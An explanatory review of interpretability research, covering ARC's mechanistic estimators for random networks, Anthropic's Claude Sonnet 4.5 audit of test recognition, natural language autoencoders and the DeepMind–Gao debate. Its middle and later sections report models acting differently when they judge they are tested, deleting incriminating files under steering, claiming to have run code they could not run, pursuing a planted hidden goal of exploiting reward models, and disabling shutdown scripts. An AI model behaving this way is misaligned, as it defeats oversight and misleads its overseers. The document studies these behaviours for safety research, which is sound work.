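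A commenter on *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026) reported solving the problem in a private repository. The commenter's AI-written summary gives 0.953019 as both the network's accuracy and its sampled accuracy. This is suspicious, because even a sample of a million random inputs would typically be off by about 0.0002, so a figure deduced from the weights alone should not match it to six decimal places. More likely, the method sorts the mistakes in one sample into categories after they have happened.

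### Random networks as a starting point

The centre regards feature-by-feature analysis as a warm-up, and wants an algorithm that can produce estimates for any network. Its central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that for every architecture some mechanistic estimator *G* does at least as well as sampling:

$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(G(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon)-\mathbb{E}_x M_\theta(c,x)\big)^2\Big]\le \varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x M_\theta(c,x)\big]$$

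*M<sub>θ</sub>* is the network with weights *θ*, and *π* is an explanation of it whose length is at most a constant times that of the weights. The estimator is allowed as much time as it takes to run the network on 1/*ε*² inputs, and the right-hand side is the error from averaging the network's outputs on that many inputs. The input has two parts so that *π* cannot simply contain the answer. The estimator has to find the average over *x* for a randomly chosen *c*, which amounts to answering many questions about the same network. The centre admits that it has no formal definition of "mechanistic".

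Untrained networks are the easiest place to start, because random weights contain no learned structure to explain. In May 2026, the centre reported a method that beats sampling on them. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, take the weights of one particular random multilayer perceptron and calculate its average output over Gaussian inputs without running it once. (Wilson Wu also led the study that used compact proofs on permutation networks.)

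The calculation is simple for a single neuron. If its input weights are 3 and 4, its weighted sum is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 5, since 3² + 4² = 5². The average of its ReLU output is then

$$\frac{5}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 1.99$$

Later layers are harder because their inputs are correlated and no longer Gaussian. Wu and colleagues therefore pass cumulants, numbers that summarize the whole distribution, from layer to layer. First-order cumulants are means, second-order ones are variances and covariances, and higher-order ones measure departures from a Gaussian distribution. Multiplying by a weight matrix changes the cumulants in a known way. At each activation function, the method approximates the new cumulants with the first terms of a series. Keeping higher orders makes the answer more accurate but requires more computation.

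For a network of width *n* and a target squared error of *ε*², sampling takes time proportional to *n*²/*ε*², and the new method takes time proportional to *n*/*ε*². The proof assumes a fixed depth, a small enough error target and polynomial activation functions. In experiments with ReLU networks of width 256 and four hidden layers, the method outperformed sampling at compute budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that in some cases the method needed less than a hundredth as many arithmetic operations, though it often took longer to run because nobody had optimised the code.

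The advantage was greatest for rare events. With *N* samples, it is nearly impossible to estimate a probability well below 1/*N*. With about the same computation, the new method sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/*N* to within 30% of the true value. Rare events matter to the centre because it ultimately hopes to estimate how often a model would do something catastrophic that never appears in testing.

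The method depends on the weights being random. The activations are then close to Gaussian, and low-order cumulants capture most of the difference. Training can make specific high-order cumulants important, and the method would drop them. The centre plans to give the estimator advice about which cumulants to track, and to update it at every step of training. It compares this to a proof by induction, with random networks as part of the base case. Nobody has found the inductive step yet. In November 2025 the centre reported substantial but incomplete progress on networks with two layers where only the second is trained, and in June 2026 Winer wrote that the centre did not fully understand a single non-trivial example of finding structure and using it as advice. The networks that find the second-largest number are also recurrent, and the centre expects even random recurrent networks to be much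 harder than random multilayer perceptrons because they reuse the same weights at every step.

The centre had also made a stronger conjecture, that a mechanistic estimator could always keep its total squared error, summed over *N*, finite. This would make it strictly better than sampling, whose squared error with *N* samples shrinks like 1/*N*, so that the total grows without limit, like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …. In *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) report on 4 December that the stronger conjecture holds in several cases, such as estimating the fraction of assignments that satisfy a random logical formula. But an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to the general claim. The original principle, which requires only that a mechanistic estimator match sampling, is still open.

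### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (June 2026) invited the public to estimate the average output of random multilayer perceptrons as accurately as possible, using no more than a fixed amount of arithmetic. Contestants could use any method, including sampling, but the centre strongly expected the best possible methods to be mechanistic.

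In the first main round, however, the best methods tended to be variations on sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. The networks were 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026) surveys the contestants' published methods and reports that the leading ones ran the network on inputs chosen to spread evenly in all directions, and saved computation by skipping neurons that rarely fire. At layer 32, a new mechanistic method had less than a quarter of the error of one version of Wu and colleagues' algorithm, but about eight times the error of a method with evenly spread inputs.

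This result doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns networks that are much wider than they are deep. Wu and colleagues conjecture that their method's error depends on the ratio of depth to width, raised to the power of the highest order they track. That ratio was 1/64 in their experiments with four hidden layers and 1/8 in the contest's first round. To make mechanistic methods more competitive, the organisers made the second round's networks 1,024 wide and 16 deep, which brings the ratio back to 1/64. That round closed on 17 October, with winners due in mid-November. A win for a mechanistic method would show that the approach works on wide networks, but the first round already showed that depth is a serious problem for it, even in untrained networks.

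### Explanations that nobody can read

One could object that predicting a network's accuracy isn't the same as understanding it. The cumulant method produces a long list of numbers and then an accuracy estimate, and someone who read the list would learn very little. An estimator for a trained language model could be just as opaque.

The centre agrees. *Competing with sampling* says that an explanation may be as large as the network and as incomprehensible to a person, and that an algorithm, not a human, will read it. *AlgZoo* calls the centre's approach "ambitious" and "mechanistic" but perhaps not "interpretability". (The published summary of *Low probability estimation*, a talk by the centre's Jacob Hilton, is more generous and suggests that the matching sampling principle could serve as a formal definition of mechanistic interpretability.)

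A commenter asked Christiano, who returned to the centre as executive director in 2026, what such an explanation of a chess program would look like. He replied that it should predict how often the program wins from a given position, using less computation than playing the games, and help to find positions where the program fails. Nobody would learn the rules of chess from it. In games where the program wasn't trying to win, the estimated chance of winning would be lower, but the explanation would never include a statement that the program wasn't trying.

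An unreadable explanation might be enough for catching rare failures. One that a person finds satisfying might not be enough, since the account of leave-one-out maximums is easy to follow but doesn't show which sequences the 432-parameter network gets wrong. But an unreadable explanation can only be used to answer questions that somebody has thought to ask and can state precisely, whereas a person who understands a mechanism may notice a problem that nobody thought to look for.

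There is also no evidence yet that unreadable explanations are easier to find. Christiano hopes that if gradient descent can find a complicated behaviour, a similar search can find its explanation with a similar amount of computation, but he thinks the chance of this is less than even. He says that explaining the AlgZoo networks would be "a huge milestone". So far, the trained networks whose explanations come closest to meeting the centre's standard are small enough for a person to understand too.

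## Claude Sonnet 4.5: changing behaviour with partial understanding

Nobody can explain a commercial language model as fully as the Alignment Research Center explained its ten-parameter network, but the companies that build such models still have to decide whether to release them. In September 2025 Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 after an audit that included experiments on the model's activations. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the safety report for the release, says that, as far as Anthropic knows, this was the first such audit of a leading language model.

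Sonnet 4.5's test results in the audit were suspiciously good. In one set of 100 scenarios, which Anthropic calls honeypots, the model works for an invented company and gets an opportunity to do something wrong, such as deleting evidence against itself. An earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4, did something wrong in about 11% of them. Sonnet 4.5 never did, but over 80% of the time it wrote that the scenario looked like a test.

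Models rarely misbehave when they mention that they might be in a test, so the results might show only how Sonnet 4.5 acts when it recognises one. Discarding the responses that mention a test would solve the problem only if the model always said when it recognised one. The researchers wanted to know whether it sometimes recognised tests without saying so, and how it would behave if they could prevent it from recognising them.

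### Signs that the model recognised tests

The researchers started with an open-ended search, training a sparse autoencoder on the model's middle layer and looking for features whose activity had grown between an early version of the model and the finished one. On several tests for misbehaviour, the features that increased most included those for fake or suspicious content, fiction, machine-generated text and discussions of AI safety. For the honeypots, they measured activity only on the prompts, so the model's remarks about tests can't explain the increase. On ordinary documents, feature activity hardly changed.

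They also compared the scores that Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4 give to each possible next token, and exaggerated the difference:

$$z = z_{4.5} + \alpha\,(z_{4.5} - z_{4})$$

With α = 1, a token that scores 3 in the new model and 1 in the old one gets 5. Text generated from these scores mentioned tests more often, sometimes in scenarios where the ordinary Sonnet 4.5 had not mentioned one. This suggests that the ordinary model may have recognised those scenarios as tests too.

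### Subtracting a direction

To find out whether recognition affects behaviour, the researchers used steering vectors. The simplest way to make one is to write two prompts that differ in a single respect. One of Anthropic's pairs was "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". The researchers recorded the activations at the last token of each prompt and subtracted one from the other. They then subtracted a multiple of the result from the activations at every token of a test:

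$$v = h_{\text{fictional}} - h_{\text{real}}, \qquad h' = h - \alpha v$$

Suppose an activation has only three numbers, and the two prompts give (4, 1, 3) and (1, 1, 2). The vector is the difference, (3, 0, 1). The second number cancels because it is the same for both prompts. Subtracting the vector with α = 0.5 changes a test activation of (5, 2, 2) to (3.5, 2, 1.5). If the first number represents fiction and the third represents caution, the experimenter has reduced both, perhaps without knowing it.

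Anthropic tried 14 directions, four from pairs of prompts and ten from sparse autoencoders. On the honeypots, subtracting any of them made the model mention tests less often. Its behaviour changed less consistently:

| Test | Mentions a test, unsteered | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Misaligned actions, steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | 0–9%, depending on the direction |
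| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

In one honeypot, the model has been giving a company's trade secrets to students, and a maintenance window lets it delete the files without leaving a record. The unsteered model emphatically refused to delete them and did not mention a test. After the researchers subtracted a direction for being tested, the model did its routine work and then deleted the files.

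*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, December 2025) summarises the audit as revealing misalignment "at a rate of roughly 8%". That is about the highest rate for any direction on one set of tests, and most of the other directions gave 5% or less. With only 100 prompts, a rate of 8% is uncertain by about five percentage points either way.

If the steering only removed the model's recognition of tests, that recognition could account for much of the improvement over Sonnet 4 on the honeypots, but very little of it on research sabotage, where Sonnet 4 had misbehaved more than 40% of the time. Zvi Mowshowitz makes a similar point from behaviour alone in *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, noting that the model also improved on tests it could not distinguish from ordinary use.

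### What else the steering might have changed

Any strong enough disturbance might make a model misbehave. To check this, the researchers steered with ten random features from the sparse autoencoder. These reduced mentions of tests less than the chosen features did and produced no misaligned actions. Because the random features were applied at the same strength, this is good evidence that the chosen features' effects didn't come from disturbance alone. The comparison is less exact for the vectors from prompt pairs, which varied in length and were scaled separately. The researchers also set the strengths by hand, aiming for the largest visible effects that didn't garble the text.

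Random features don't show whether a vector combines recognising tests with something else that restrains the model. Anthropic considers this unlikely, since the prompts contain nothing about good or bad behaviour, but can't rule it out. The objection seems to apply especially to the feature for fake or suspicious content, which raises the scores of words such as "fraud". A model that is less alert to fraud might commit it more readily even if it still recognised the test.

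Steering could also have damaged the model's reasoning. That would fit the example with the deleted files, where the model acted without any of its usual discussion of right and wrong. In another scenario, however, the steered model trained a system on real users' data marked "do not use" and wrote that doing so violated the stated policy, so it had evidently understood the rule.

Makelov and colleagues' warning about patches also applies to steering, since adding a vector can change behaviour through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. Anthropic therefore looked for a connection between features and misbehaviour without steering. The researchers collected ten responses to each honeypot from an earlier version of the model, which occasionally misbehaved. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the activity of four features linked to recognising tests predicted misbehaviour slightly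 better than chance. These features may play some part in the model's normal behaviour, but they leave most of the variation unexplained.

A fuller check would measure many behaviours at once. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) describes one way to do this on three smaller models, using only the steering vectors that reliably change their target behaviour, about 50 per model. The researchers apply each vector on six sets of prompts, from ambiguous requests to borderline harmful ones, and measure the effect on all the other behaviours. A table of these effects for Sonnet 4.5 could show whether the vectors for recognising tests also reduce honesty or caution.

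### Steering later models

Anthropic repeated the experiment with better controls on later models. For Claude Opus 4.6, it made the control vectors from pairs of neutral sentences, such as one about a train arriving at a station and one about it leaving. These controls match the vectors under test more closely because they come from the same procedure.

Steering with one direction, which contrasts being tested with having a conversation, moderately increased misaligned behaviour in long simulated conversations. The model mostly became more willing to help with misuse and to follow harmful instructions from whoever had set it up. The other directions and the controls had much smaller effects. Misbehaviour stayed near zero under all steering in three tests of whether the model would commit sabotage, falsely report crimes or use blackmail.

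Anthropic also checked whether the steering had removed the model's recognition of tests or only its remarks about them, using an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. On the blackmail test, steering almost eliminated the remarks, but the oracle still found signs of recognition in a fairly high share of responses. The steered results could therefore understate how badly the model would behave if it didn't recognise the test at all. They could also overstate the danger in real use. Anthropic points out that asking whether a situation is a test may be part of how the model detects attempts at misuse, and it could do the same outside tests.

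The problem has continued in newer models. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 often recognised tests and reasoned about being graded, sometimes without saying so. Anthropic also reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, though this had affected its behaviour only modestly so far.

By September the method had changed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, reports that an AI investigator read written descriptions of the model's activations in conversations that Anthropic's monitoring had flagged. Its section on the model's internals reports no steering. In one conversation, the model claimed that a new strategy for a computer game had won "in my runs", although it could not run code. The descriptions of its activations at those words included the statement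 that it had "never actually ran it in the session".

### Putting activations into words

The descriptions come from a natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built from two copies of a language model. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation *h* and writes a short text *t* about it. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the text and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimises

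$$\lVert h - R(t)\rVert^2$$

where *R*(*t*) is the rebuilt activation. A sparse autoencoder has to describe an activation with a fixed list of features, but this method can use any words. Nothing in the formula requires the words to be true, however, or even readable. To get readable text, the researchers first train both copies on summaries of text passages that another model has written.

The researchers tested the method by editing a description. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyme after a line ending in "grab it", and the description of its activation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and changed related words to match. They then reconstructed activations from both versions and used the difference as a steering vector. When strong enough, steering changed the rhyme about half the time, usually to "mouse" or "house". The descriptions can therefore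 contain information that affects the output.

The descriptions can also contain false claims. A description of text about a historical dynasty may name a king whom the text never mentions. According to *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders*, 64% of the Opus 4.6 verbaliser's claims about a text's theme were right, compared with 28% of its claims about particular people or things and 24% of its claims about details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading the descriptions for themes and giving more weight to claims that recur at neighbouring tokens.

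*How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders* also reports an experiment on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. The experimenters trained one autoencoder in the usual way and another that started from deliberately false summaries. The first explained 70% of the variance in the activations. The second explained 68%, although 99.3% of its claims were implausible. Even for the first autoencoder, training to rebuild activations reduced the share of plausible claims from 21% to 7.6%. The two autoencoders may have scored similarly because both kinds of description quote the latest token correctly and that part matters most for rebuilding the activation. The result might not hold for larger models, but it shows that a description can allow accurate reconstruction without being true.

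Claims that a model recognised a test are especially hard to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such claims appear more often for tests than for real conversations, and less often for tests rewritten to be more realistic. This is what we would expect if the descriptions are accurate. But the verbaliser is also a capable language model, so it might infer from an activation that the scenario looks artificial even if the original model did not. Powerful probes on Othello-GPT raised the same doubt.

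### Judging methods by tasks

Nanda's team had once hoped to reverse engineer networks completely. By December 2025 it was disappointed with the field's progress and had changed its goal to solving particular problems on the way to making advanced AI safe. Its leading example was the Sonnet 4.5 audit, in which Anthropic's researchers could still show that an important safety test had stopped working as intended, although their understanding of the model was very incomplete.

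Google DeepMind recommends choosing a larger goal and then a proxy task, a measurable problem on today's models that should indicate progress toward that goal. If the goal is to stop future models from behaving differently when tested, the proxy task might be to suppress that behaviour in a current model. The team regrets spending much of 2024 reducing sparse autoencoders' reconstruction error, because nobody knew how low it had to be for the method to be useful.

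The team also recommends starting with simple methods, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning. For example, it studied why Gemini 2.5 Pro, while working on mathematics problems, sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down. From the model's reasoning, the researchers guessed that it was confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied, so they didn't examine its activations.

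According to the team, a vector from one pair of prompts outperformed the sparse autoencoder's features in the Sonnet 4.5 audit, despite years of work on autoencoders. This comparison slightly understates the autoencoder's usefulness, since the team had first used it to find the growing features for fiction and fakery. In the long simulated conversations, its feature for suspicious content was also one of the two directions that increased several kinds of bad behaviour.

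The audit also began without a proxy task. Jack Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic did the work, told the DeepMind researchers that it began with curiosity about what steering would do. He uses measurable tasks mainly as a final check. The researchers needed to choose vectors by how well they suppressed recognition. Choosing them by how much misbehaviour they caused would have ruined the experiment, because it would have selected vectors that cause misbehaviour for any reason.

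DeepMind's researchers accept that people can optimise a proxy task until it no longer tracks the real goal. Their example is a lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now". The detector would get a perfect score on a test full of such admissions and miss any real deception. They advise researchers to keep looking for ways a task could stop tracking its goal, and to replace the task when it does.

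### Searching for a hidden goal

A proxy task can test understanding directly. In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to have a goal it would not reveal, and challenged four teams to find it. The goal was to exploit errors in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. The researchers had trained the model on invented documents about these errors. One error was a preference for recipes containing chocolate, and the model then added chocolate even to recipes where it made no sense.

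The teams didn't know what kind of goal to look for. Three of them had the model's weights and training data, and found the goal using sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and conversations with the model. The fourth could only send the model prompts, and didn't find it.

Because the organisers knew the answer, a wrong explanation couldn't pass just because it was plausible. But the result doesn't show that the teams found the goal by analysing the network itself. Google DeepMind objects that the training data included some obviously suspicious documents, so some solutions amounted to a sophisticated text search. The training data of a model with a real hidden goal might contain no such documents.

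Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later gave the same model to AI agents without the training data, which removed the easiest shortcut. Agents that could read descriptions of the model's activations found the cause of its behaviour more often than agents with other tools. However, someone had planted the goal deliberately, and a goal that arose by accident might be less distinct.

The task can also be much smaller. If one direction in a model's activations controls its refusals, removing that direction should make the model answer harmful requests. Anyone with access to the model can check this.

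### The case for full understanding

Leo Gao, who led the work on weight-sparse transformers, defended the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, also in December 2025. He compares experiments on behaviour to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each printed value gives a little information, and a programmer can spend a long time building a misleading picture from them. A debugger that shows each step of the program often reveals at once that several assumptions were wrong. Gao expects understanding to help most where two explanations predict the same behaviour, as they might if a model were only pretending to share its developers' aims.

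Sonnet 4.5 is a good example of his point. Steering may have stopped the model from recognising tests, or it may have weakened something else that restrains it, and the model would delete the files in either case. DeepMind's researchers mention the second possibility and say they don't think it happened, but the audit doesn't show which explanation is right. Without knowing that, Anthropic could still conclude that it needed more realistic tests, but it couldn't say how often the model would misbehave in real use.

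Gao also argues that future systems will probably differ from current models, and that a method is more likely to keep working on them if people know why it works. He compares working without that knowledge to fixing software by switching settings on and off until the fault disappears. In a possible example reported by Nanda's team, the clearer prompt always stopped Gemini from resisting shutdown, but the research group Palisade found that some of OpenAI's coding models still occasionally resisted with the same prompt. Nanda's team could only guess at the reason because it had no access to those models' internals.

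Gao proposes two strict tests in reply to the complaint that nobody can measure progress toward full understanding. For a feature, researchers would replace its activations with ones predicted from a written explanation, as Tigges and colleagues later did for neurons. For a circuit, they would use causal scrubbing. The network should perform as well as before in both cases. Gao admits that every existing method scores "precisely zero" on the strongest versions of these tests, but he sees this as room for improvement. He thinks researchers avoid strict tests because passing one makes a circuit look no more impressive in a paper than passing a weak one.

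His own sparse circuits fail too, though they are far smaller than GPT-2's circuit for indirect objects. A score of zero also can't show whether a method is close to passing or has no chance. To measure progress, researchers have to use weaker tests, which explanations can pass for the wrong reasons.

A commenter on Gao's essay doubts that the goal is possible, because a large model contains more detail about the world than any person could hold in mind. Requiring only that a person could answer any particular question, given enough time, doesn't help much. To be certain of an answer, the person would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model overrides it, which again requires knowing everything in the model. An approximate answer would be easier, but even that is difficult when components compensate for damage or work against each other, as the backup and negative heads in GPT-2 do.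 The commenter also asks how the ambitious programme differs from the pragmatic one if approximate answers are enough.

Another commenter suggests that a fuller explanation of a model might make problems harder to hide, and could show developers what to fix. Pragmatic methods often find a warning sign inside a model, and developers will be tempted to train the model until the sign disappears. That training might hide the sign without changing the behaviour. The suggestion is plausible but untested, since nobody has such an explanation of a large model.

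### Priorities and disagreements

Much of the argument is about how to divide researchers' time. Google DeepMind wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and gives extra weight to the possibility that very powerful AI will arrive within two to five years. It calls full reverse engineering one bet among several and doesn't want it to stop. Gao values measurable results too. The commenter who thinks full explanations are impossible likes most of the projects Gao lists, and suspects the two would largely agree on what to do next. Someone who expected powerful AI to take longer could accept all of DeepMind's evidence and still choose Gao's programme.

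DeepMind's researchers and Gao do disagree about what counts as success. The researchers want to judge ambitious work by what it makes possible on other tasks, while Gao wants to judge an explanation by how closely it reproduces the network. The steering vector for Sonnet 4.5 meets DeepMind's standard but not Gao's, whereas a circuit that passed causal scrubbing but helped with nothing else would meet only Gao's.

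They also make different predictions about small models. DeepMind's researchers think that studies of toy networks, or of GPT-2 small, too easily end up explaining quirks that larger models don't share. Gao expects the same patterns to recur, so that by fully explaining GPT-1, researchers would learn how to build an interpretable GPT-2. His prediction is untested because nobody has fully explained GPT-1.

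Finally, they disagree about how useful it is to study a model's internals. The DeepMind team used to think experiments on internals were more rigorous than experiments on behaviour, but no longer does, because both can mislead. Gao thinks a good enough account of the internals could settle questions that no amount of behavioural evidence can. For Sonnet 4.5, that account would have to trace how signs of a test in the prompt affect the decision to delete a file. Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that it did not yet understand that mechanism, and suggested looking for the circuit.
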